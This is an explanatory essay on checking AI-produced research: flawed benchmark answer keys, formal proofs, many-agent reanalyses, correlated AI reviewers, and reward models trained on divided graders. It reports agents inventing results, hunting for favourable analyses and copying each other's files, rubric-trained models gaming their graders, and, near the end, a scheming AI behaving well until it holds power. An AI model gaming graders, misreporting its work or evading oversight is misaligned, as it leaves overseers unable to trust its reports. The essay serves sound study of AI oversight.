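There were no established correct answers against which to check the new materials or the chip layouts. Developers often avoid this difficulty by testing AI systems on questions that experts have already answered. Graders treat these answers as correct, or "ground truth", but the experts can be wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right. The graders had at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model found errors in the human solutions. These errors were ordinary mistakes, so the experts did not have to agree on a new standard of proof.

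Graders who recheck answers only when the AI disagrees with the answer key will miss any mistake the AI shares with the person who wrote the key. Because they never recheck answers marked correct, their review can raise the AI's score but never lower it. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of those answers.

The risk is greater when developers deliberately collect questions that AI systems fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of some 2,500 difficult questions published in 2025, kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. Suppose that 5% of the questions people submit have a wrong key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. Nearly all the questions with wrong keys survive the filter, because the right answer counts as a failure, but only a fifth of the sound ones do. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is then

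0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology answers in 2025. It used an AI system to compare the answers with the scientific literature and had human experts check a sample. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers did their own review of a similar group of questions and put the figure at about 18%. Even at the lower rate, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%, and one that scored much higher would probably have learned some of the answer key's mistakes. The makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions.

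The two audits differ partly because experts don't always agree that an answer is wrong. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, which decayed within milliseconds, and chemists expect it would be solid and fairly reactive. Whether it counts as a noble gas on Earth depends on what the question means, which chemistry can't settle. The makers can correct a miscalculated answer, but they need to reword or remove a question like this one.

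### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can avoid most of these disagreements by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how strange the method is or whether any expert finds it convincing. The program only has to apply fixed rules, whereas the software that checked the A-Lab's results had to pick which of many crystals best explained noisy measurements.

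In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It shows that a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even if the outside force acting on it is smooth. A computer has checked the proof, so experts have no reason to dispute its reasoning.

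Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone formalising the theorem carelessly defined "force" in a way that let it become infinite, producing infinite speed would be easy. The checker would accept the proof, and the theorem would be true but worthless. To rule this out, mathematicians have to read the definitions, though not the whole proof. That is much less work than checking thousands of steps, but it requires people who understand the problem.

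Even a statement that is faithful to the official problem may not be the one everybody cares about. The official wording of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof that the equations break down, but many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, also in a form that computers can check, as Terence Tao described on his blog. Someone who says that the September result did not really solve the problem is disagreeing about what the claim should say, which is the one kind of disagreement that a checker leaves open. Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about who deserves credit for the method, but that doesn't affect whether either theorem is true.

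## If many AI systems agree, does that confirm a result?

Scientists can't write most of their claims in a form that a proof checker accepts. An overseer could instead give the data to a hundred AI agents, or the paper to several AI reviewers, and see whether they agree. Their agreement is good evidence for a claim if they tested it in different ways and got the same answer. But they may also agree because they learned the same habits in training or copied one another, and then a hundred agents may provide little more evidence than one.

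### Five thousand analyses

Organisers of human many-analyst studies need months or years to coordinate dozens of teams. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents instead and collected 4,946 analyses. Each agent received a dataset and a hypothesis, chose its own methods, wrote and ran the code, and reported whether the data supported the hypothesis. Some agents got the red-card data that 29 human teams had analysed. Others used data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers to test whether it slowed them down. The rest used US election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

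Much of the disagreement between the human teams had come from an ambiguous question, so Bertran and colleagues told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents still disagreed. On the television question, even the analyses that passed a validity check produced both positive and negative estimates.

Bertran and colleagues gave each of four models five sets of instructions, or personas. The sceptical persona suspected that the hypothesis was false, the neutral one had no opinion, and the enthusiastic one assumed it was true. A fourth had to search many analyses for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis. The most extreme persona had the same task, plus an order in capitals that told the model to maximise the evidence and ended "I DONT CARE HOW".

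Replacing the sceptical persona with the most extreme one raised the share of agents who found support by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming question. Results differed only modestly between the sceptical and enthusiastic personas, so telling an agent what to expect mattered much less than telling it to keep searching.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or no proper measure of uncertainty. About 67% passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs by the sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic personas, but more than half of those by the two searching personas. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

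Screening could not close the gap because the auditor checked whether each analysis was acceptable, while an agent can also bias a result by choosing among acceptable analyses. Suppose there are twenty defensible ways to analyse the imaginary drug trial, and six of them favour the drug. Agents that pick one at random will report a benefit 30% of the time. An agent that runs all twenty and submits one of the six will report a benefit every time, and a reviewer who sees only the report will find nothing wrong with it. Bertran and colleagues' auditor had a record of the searching and often flagged it. But an agent can also go straight to a favourable method without trying the others, which leaves no search in the record.

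The auditor rejected 18% of runs by agents using its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have overlooked mistakes that it was also prone to make. In fewer than 1% of runs, an agent confused the direction of the effect and reported support for the opposite of what it had found. The auditor missed some of these errors, but a simple program caught them.

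Agents can disagree even when they share the same persona and model. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) found that results varied between runs with identical settings, and recommended many runs with models from at least two providers. Disagreement can also begin before the analysis, when models turn text into numbers. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines this with transcripts of earnings calls, treating each model as a different instrument for measuring the same text.

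### One market, 150 agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced the disagreement to particular forks, meaning choices in an analysis with two or more defensible options. They gave 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They asked the agents six questions about how the market had changed, modeled on the finance study with 164 human teams. Each agent worked in isolation because agents in trial runs had found and copied each other's files. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

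| What changed over time? | Choice that best explained the spread | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | Use logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| How far a trade moves the price | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Volatility | Use logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Keep or ignore the sign of a correlation | 17% |
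| What dealers earn on a trade | How to weight large and small trades | 14% |

Agents who counted dollars found that trading volume had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. Both can be true if the average share price rose. The agents were disagreeing about what "volume" meant, since among those who made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

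Agents running the same model tended to make the same choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next. All the Claude Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price swings over short and long periods. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. An overseer who asked only the OpenAI agents would have seen almost no sign that this choice mattered.

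All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier study had calculated relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year. Even so, the agents' agreement hid a source of uncertainty, because human experts had been divided on this choice.

Next, AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. About 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. Over all six questions, 28% moved towards the middle of the group and 36% away from it. In the human study, by contrast, the spread shrank as teams received feedback.

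Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Within the measures that agents converged on, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents who had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios in the top-rated reports. On trading volume, 87% of those who had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars. If good arguments had persuaded the agents, most of the changes on trading volume should have gone the same way. Gao and Xiao concluded that the agents were mostly imitating the reports. An overseer who saw only the final estimates could easily have mistaken the convergence for scientific progress.

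### Listing the forks first

Most of the 150 agents had found the same few forks, the points where an analyst must choose between defensible options. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a cheaper method, agentic multiverse analysis, in which one agent lists the forks directly. A multiverse analysis runs many combinations of the options and reports how often the conclusion holds.

In their version, one agent first reproduces the published result from the original data and code. A second lists the choices behind the result and the options for each. A third grades every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and picks the significance test before anyone runs the alternatives, so that nobody can choose a test to suit the results. A fourth writes the program that runs the combinations, and a fifth checks the code. The code check caught, for example, a test for false effects that the real effect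 had contaminated, which would have produced plausible but wrong numbers.

Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten unnamed studies from a leading management journal. The agents reproduced all ten original results. They then listed 1,857 options, rejected 281 as invalid, and ran 1,755 combinations. A typical paper took about three hours and cost $56. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Paper | Combinations with the published direction | Also statistically significant | What the agents found |
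|---|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | The result holds up well |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | The result holds with the authors' preferred model |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the supporting analyses fail another check |
| A | 100% | 30% | The typical effect is about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The published test overstated the certainty |
| H | 77% | 0% | No combination passes the chosen test |
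| E | 22% | 0% | The published direction depends on a poor comparison group |

Paper C treated small units as independent even though the policy applied to larger areas, a problem that is easy to miss. Suppose ten states adopt a new law, and a researcher has data on a thousand firms in each. Firms in the same state share its law and much of its economy, so the researcher has closer to ten independent cases than ten thousand. When the agents corrected for this problem in Paper C, the probability of getting such a result by chance rose from below 0.1% to 15%, although the estimated effect stayed the same.

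Paper J shows why many analyses that support a result may still be weak evidence for it. Of 192 combinations, 91 supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those also found an "effect" before the treatment had taken place. The treatment can't have caused a difference that already existed, so these 90 analyses agreed because of a shared flaw.

Five of the ten papers included a specific assurance that their own data did not support, for example that a different test gave similar results. But when authors had identified an important choice and explained it, the agents' results often supported them.

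The verdicts also depended on which AI model graded the options. When Gao and Xiao repeated the process with an OpenAI model, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On three of the other four, the two models picked different significance tests. For Paper H, for example, the Claude agents picked a test that re-draws the random assignment, and no combination passed. The OpenAI model picked a test that resamples the groups, and 38% passed. Gao and Xiao say that these tests answer different questions. On the remaining paper, the OpenAI model never proposed an important adjustment, and it found support in 46% of combinations, compared with 10% for the Claude agents. The method exposes these disagreements, but someone still has to decide which options count as valid.

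In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) extended the approach to 324 finance papers and 62,409 combinations. On average, 68% of a paper's combinations gave a result in the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 16% of the claims, a single choice decided whether the result held.

These results don't show that three-quarters of finance findings are false. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, had to rebuild most of the datasets, and reproduced just 42% of the main estimates. For the claims they did reproduce, an average of 41% of combinations supported the claim. Gao and Xiao point out that a true effect can lose significance under options that add noise, so a credible study's result need not stay significant under every option.

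At a more basic level, the share of supportive combinations should not be read as the probability that a claim is true because the combinations are not a random sample from any population, as Hullman (2026) explains in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. Someone has to decide which options to include, and experts disagree about that. Suppose a claim holds under one way of measuring the outcome and fails under another, so it holds in half of the combinations. If an agent adds three more variants of the unfavourable measure, the share drops to a fifth, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

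### Forks that nobody listed

An agent that lists forks in advance can miss some. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead extracted them from the code of finished analyses. It examined 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks with 777 options in total. Only 17 of these forks both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided them substantially.

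How to calculate the standard errors, which determine the margin of error, was the choice that best predicted whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis. The same kind of choice had undermined Paper C. Two analysts can agree on how many more red cards darker-skinned players get and still disagree on whether chance could explain the difference. The link between this choice and an analysis's conclusion is only a correlation, since Balaji and colleagues did not assign the choices at random.

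Bertran and colleagues had compared analyses with a list of categories drawn up by people. Of the decisions that came up most often in the code, 60% had no counterpart on that list. About 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so an overseer who read only the reports would miss them. That figure is uncertain: it roughly doubled in one comparison when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to read the code. The count of 317 forks is also approximate, since repeated runs on the same material produced between about 281 and 317, though the common forks were stable.

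### AI reviewers who make the same points

An overseer may want AI systems to review a finished paper instead of reanalysing its data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from three AI models that are now about a year old. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

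| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms were fully useful. They also did tedious work, such as reading the authors' code. About 26% of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel therefore seems worthwhile.

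Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human ones. Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to compare each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism of the same paper from another. Two criticisms matched if they made the same point about the same thing. The judge found matches in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% of pairs from two people. It had agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set.

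These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the AI reviewers could make only five criticisms each and people often made more. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share one, 1 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms matches, or about 6%. If they make nine each and share two, 2 of 81 pairs match, or about 2%, although the reviewers have about as much in common. But the number of criticisms can't explain the whole gap. If two AI reviewers made four criticisms each, a 21% match rate would mean more than three matches among the 16 pairs, so they would agree on most of what they said, whereas two people shared only about a quarter of their criticisms.

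AI reviewers can also share misunderstandings. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to repeat the analysis. A specialist dismissed this because research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material to themselves. If three AI reviewers made this complaint because they had learned the same general rule about open science, an overseer should not count it as three separate objections. Someone could still think the rule is right and CERN should publish more.

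Kim and colleagues treated the scientists' judgements as correct, but the scientists did not always agree. When two of them judged the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they rated most criticisms as correct. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, by which this agreement is very high. The scientists agreed only 60% of the time on how significant a correct criticism was.

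### When the reviewers all miss a flaw

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can spot a bad experiment in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment designs from highly rated machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one damaging change, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical change affected only 2% of the text. A model then had to pick the sounder of the two designs, once with the original first and once with the flawed copy first.

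A model guessing at random would pick the sounder design in both orders for 25% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, because its answer often depended on which design it read first.

Outside a test, a reviewer rarely has a sound version of an experiment to compare with the flawed one. When models scored each design separately, the best model gave the sound original a higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that chose the flawed design had often noticed the relevant issue but misjudged its importance. Some dismissed the flaw as standard practice, and others took a more detailed description as a sign of rigour. Models did better at comparing designs when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one contained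 a flaw, which suggests that an overseer should ask reviewers to look for defects instead of for a general opinion.

Models from different companies often failed on the same pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all failed to pick the sounder design in both orders on 290 of the 1,858 pairs. At their overall failure rates, we would expect at most about 53 such pairs if their failures were independent.

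In some of these pairs, the planted change may not be a real flaw. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 79 of the pairs that all three models had failed, and confirmed a real flaw in 66% of them. They confirmed one in 93% of the pairs they checked where at least two models had succeeded. If the 66% rate holds for all 290 pairs that the three models failed, about 190 contain a real flaw. Shared training may not explain all of this overlap, since some flaws are harder to see than others. But whatever the cause of the overlap, relying on a panel of the three would have served an overseer badly.

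Agreement with the answer key was still informative, because the key was more likely to be right when most models agreed with it. The human checks were also limited, since only one person examined each pair, and that person knew that one of the designs contained a planted change. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all the pairs are valid.

### What an overseer can infer from agreement

A hundred AI agents might reanalyse the drug trial and all find that the protein rose about 30% less in the treated patients. If they worked separately and made different defensible choices, their agreement is good evidence that the figure doesn't depend on a programming mistake or on one way of handling missing data. But their agreement can't show that the protein tracks nerve death, and neither could a second trial that measured the same protein.

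If all hundred agents run the same model, they may all have made the same choices. For example, they might all leave out patients who quit the trial early, because that is what the model usually does. If the patients who quit were mostly those whom the drug had failed to help, all hundred estimates would be too favourable, and running another hundred agents would not reveal the problem. The agreement would show little more than how this model analyses such data.

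Agreement among AI systems can still help test whether the details missing from a written method affect the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in the details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. This suggests that the missing details had little effect on the result, but not that the team's method was right.

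Agreement adds even less when agents copy each other. If they change their answers after reading a highly rated report, the overseer has little more evidence than the report itself provides. But an agent that reads a report, finds an error in its code and corrects the result has added a new check that other people can verify. The overseer should therefore save each agent's answer from before it saw the others' work, and ask what new evidence or argument led it to change its answer.

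To separate these cases, the overseer needs to know which choices each agent made and whether agents that made different choices still reached the same result, not just how many agents agree. Using models from several companies helps, since the OpenAI and Claude agents tended to measure trading volume differently, but the shared failures on planted flaws show that it is not enough. The best checks are ones that could fail for different reasons. For the drug, that means evidence that doesn't depend on the protein, such as whether treated patients are still walking after five years.

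## What does an AI learn when its graders disagree?

An AI trained on one specialist's verdicts will learn that specialist's view of the protein. Developers usually pool verdicts from many graders, but if most graders trust the protein, the AI will learn to rely on it even if they are wrong.

### From verdicts to a score

In the usual procedure, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes it, graders compare pairs of answers and developers pool their choices to build a reward model. This is a program that gives every answer a number, the reward, from which it predicts the graders' choices. In the most common version, the predicted chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

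1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.4 means about 60%. The AI then writes many answers, and the developers adjust it so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, to grade AI on research and other open-ended work. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts them because simple rules rarely determine whether an answer to an open-ended scientific question is correct. A second AI checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

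Suppose the rubric for the drug report gives 3 points for proper randomisation, 2 for handling patients who dropped out, and 5 for a valid measure of nerve death. A careful report that uses the protein to measure nerve death gets 10 out of 10 from a grader who accepts that measure and 5 from one who rejects it.

### Two schools of graders

Averaging works well against careless mistakes. If each grader has a 20% chance of misjudging a report, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven graders will be wrong only about 1% of the time. Averaging doesn't work when graders belong to rival schools, because members of the same school make the same judgement for the same reason.

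Suppose a field has two methods, M and N. The numbers below are how often a typical grader from each school approves reports using each method.

| | Method M | Method N |
|---|---|---|
| Larger school (60% of graders) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Smaller school (40% of graders) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The average for M is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and for N it is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. M ranks higher whichever method is sound, and recruiting more graders only makes that ranking more certain. If every grader judges one report of each kind, a random panel of 100 will put M ahead about 82% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 will do so about 99.9% of the time.

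An AI trained on this score will learn to use M every time, rather than dividing its work between the methods in proportion to their support. If it uses M for a fraction p of its reports, its average score is 0.54 + 0.08p, which is highest when p = 1. The result depends on whom the developers recruit. If the schools supplied equal numbers of graders, N would score 0.60 and M 0.55, and the AI would learn to use N every time.

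Averaging can also reward evasiveness. Suppose a report that describes both methods and commits to neither gets 0.65 from every grader. Its average is higher than M's or N's, although each school would prefer a report that used its own method.

Developers could combine the scores differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes methods that build a separate reward model for each group of graders and then try to raise the lowest group's score. By that rule, N beats M because N's lowest score is 0.3 and M's is 0.2. The evasive report beats both. The rule may be fair for choosing a chatbot's tone, since it protects people in the minority, but it is no better than averaging at finding the sound method.

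Developers first have to notice that their graders belong to different schools of thought. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three people labelled each online post as hateful, offensive or neither. When they split two to one, the third person might have had a different standard or simply misread the post, and three labels aren't enough to tell which. If the same people judge many posts, though, a difference in standards should show up as one person repeatedly taking the same side.

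### Experiments with divided graders

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to each rate the same 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes with a shared rubric. Differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

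The graders disagreed most about whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the AI said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. Another thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help and not claim to be offering therapy. Of the 170 answers that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither opinion.

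Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would have helped, because the psychiatrists had understood the rubric and further discussion might only have made them conform. A more exact rubric could have made their scores agree, but only by adopting one of the two opinions. A new experiment is unlikely to settle what an AI should tell patients about itself, because that is largely a question of principle. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such divisions are, and nobody trained a model on their ratings.

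Reward models can hide disagreement among graders. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgements about chatbot answers, in which graders clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% and 24% of comparisons. Length, complexity, unclear requests and similar factors contributed to more than three-quarters of the disagreements. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when graders disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every grader's choice. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying the disagreements.

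A single score would lose information even if it reflected the votes perfectly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that training on the proportion of votes turns disagreement into a smaller gap between two rewards. A small gap could therefore mean that two schools strongly disagree, or that everyone finds the answers almost equally good. An overseer would want another experiment in the first case and could pick either answer in the second.

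In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how disagreement among raters affects the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, then used the ratings to make seven models less toxic. The table compares five ways of handling disagreement.

| Ratings used in training | Average fall in toxicity score |
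|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Training was less effective when it used only unanimous ratings, perhaps partly because this left little data. People disagreed about some 85% of the answers. An AI judge measured toxicity, and human experts agreed with it 85% of the time.

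The models also learned their graders' standards. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These differences are modest, and they concern tone. Chatbot users' opinions about tone matter in themselves, but a research method can be wrong even if it is popular.

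Rubrics can have a similar influence. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), copies of one small model gained different strengths when trained on rubrics from different sources. GPT-5's rubrics most improved how fully the model covered a task's requirements, while another set improved its general reasoning more.

### Training for approval

Some developers already train AI to plan research this way. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used one model to extract research goals and rubrics from thousands of papers. A second model wrote plans for reaching the goals, and a copy of it made before training graded the plans against the rubrics. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time, although they usually found the original's plans more feasible.

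Rubrics taken from papers tend to reward the methods those papers used, so in a divided field the AI would learn most from whichever school published more. Goel and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the grader became less reliable during training. Its scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps the scores from a stronger AI grader no longer showed the same improvement, so they used the model from step 100. Developers of the most capable models can't rely on this safeguard because they have no stronger grader to use.

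Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. As a small model trained against rubrics, they tracked which criteria the grader newly credited it with meeting, and had three leading AI models check those credits. In medicine, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

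A second problem arose even with the strong grader. The three checking models rated the trained model's medical answers above the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the original's answers higher on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. All the judges were AI models and may make the same mistakes, but the result is what one would expect if training improves whatever the grader checks at the expense of what it doesn't.

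*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the grader and study how the model learns to exploit it. They could use the same design to plant one school's preference for M and measure how soon the model stops using N.

### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One leading plan is for AI agents to do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to establish whether the next is safe. The work would end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

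One reason is the pressure to win approval. Training on reviewers' verdicts discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 80, and training eliminates 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20. Reviewers would then miss 20 of the remaining 28 mistakes, or 71%. As many mistakes get past review as before, but the reviewers trust the agent more because they now find only 8. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers suggest that the number of hidden mistakes could even increase.

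Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might design a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", and the AI under test could infer from the name what the researchers are looking for. Such mistakes are most dangerous before anyone has noticed the first example, because after that a simple program can often search for them.

A harder problem would arise if agents used arguments that people can't follow. An agent might rely on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. A proof checker can verify a long mathematical argument that nobody fully understands, but it can't verify a judgement about how an AI will behave after release. Reviewers would have to trust the agent's judgement, which is what they were supposed to be checking. They would also have far more research to read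 and less time for each paper.

Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often such mistakes occur, and human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. The rubric experiments support their point about pressure, at least for small models. Their point about arguments beyond human understanding is more speculative because it concerns AI systems much more capable than people.

### Ten papers with one assumption

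A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is unreliable.

They give no figures, but suppose the overseer initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of the claim become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, a probability above 99.99%.

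Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption that is 80% likely to hold. If it fails, the results show nothing about the claim, whose probability stays at 50%. Suppose also that the results can't test the assumption, because they would look just as good if it were false. The probability of the claim is then

0.8 × (59,049 ÷ 59,050) + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90.

The chance that the agent is scheming is therefore about one in ten. An overseer who treated the papers as independent would put it at about one in 59,000. The table shows how much different kinds of further evidence would help.

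| Further evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| A hundred more papers that depend on the assumption | 90% |
| One 3-to-1 result that doesn't depend on it | 96% |
| A test that makes the assumption 95% likely | 97.5% |

AI agents could easily produce the hundred papers, but those wouldn't help. The agents may also share more assumptions than human researchers do, as the overlap between AI reviewers suggests. The people checking the work also share biases. An overseer could find shared assumptions more easily by asking for only the few most important papers, but would then depend on whoever chose them.

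The 80% is a judgement, and experts may disagree about it even if they agree about every result in all ten papers. An expert who thinks the assumption is 99% likely to hold would put the claim at 99.5%, and one who thinks it is 50% likely to hold would put the claim at 75%.

### When correction comes too late

Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes because researchers kept testing. Physicists checked Weber's claim with other detectors, and the main harm from the error was lost time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

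Alignment researchers also can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge from this evidence how the AI will behave after release. If that judgement is too optimistic, the mistake may not become clear until the AI has caused harm.

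The protein in the drug trial is also a stand-in, but doctors can follow a limited number of patients for five years and stop the treatment if it fails. Developers could likewise release an AI to a few users first, which would catch many faults. But a scheming AI might behave well until it had more power, and then prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

Early failures may be mild enough to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. But methods that work on these models may fail on more capable ones. Researchers can correct a series of small failures, but they can't count on small failures coming before a serious one.

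### Starting with work that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned. Others can repeat such experiments and test rival explanations faster than biologists can run theirs, and they can examine a model's workings more freely than neuroscientists can examine a brain.

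Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, which he defines as work people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to learn how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research. For example, suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. Researchers could train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it did well, that would be evidence that what it learns from problems people can grade will carry over to the third level. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which oversight methods help people find them.

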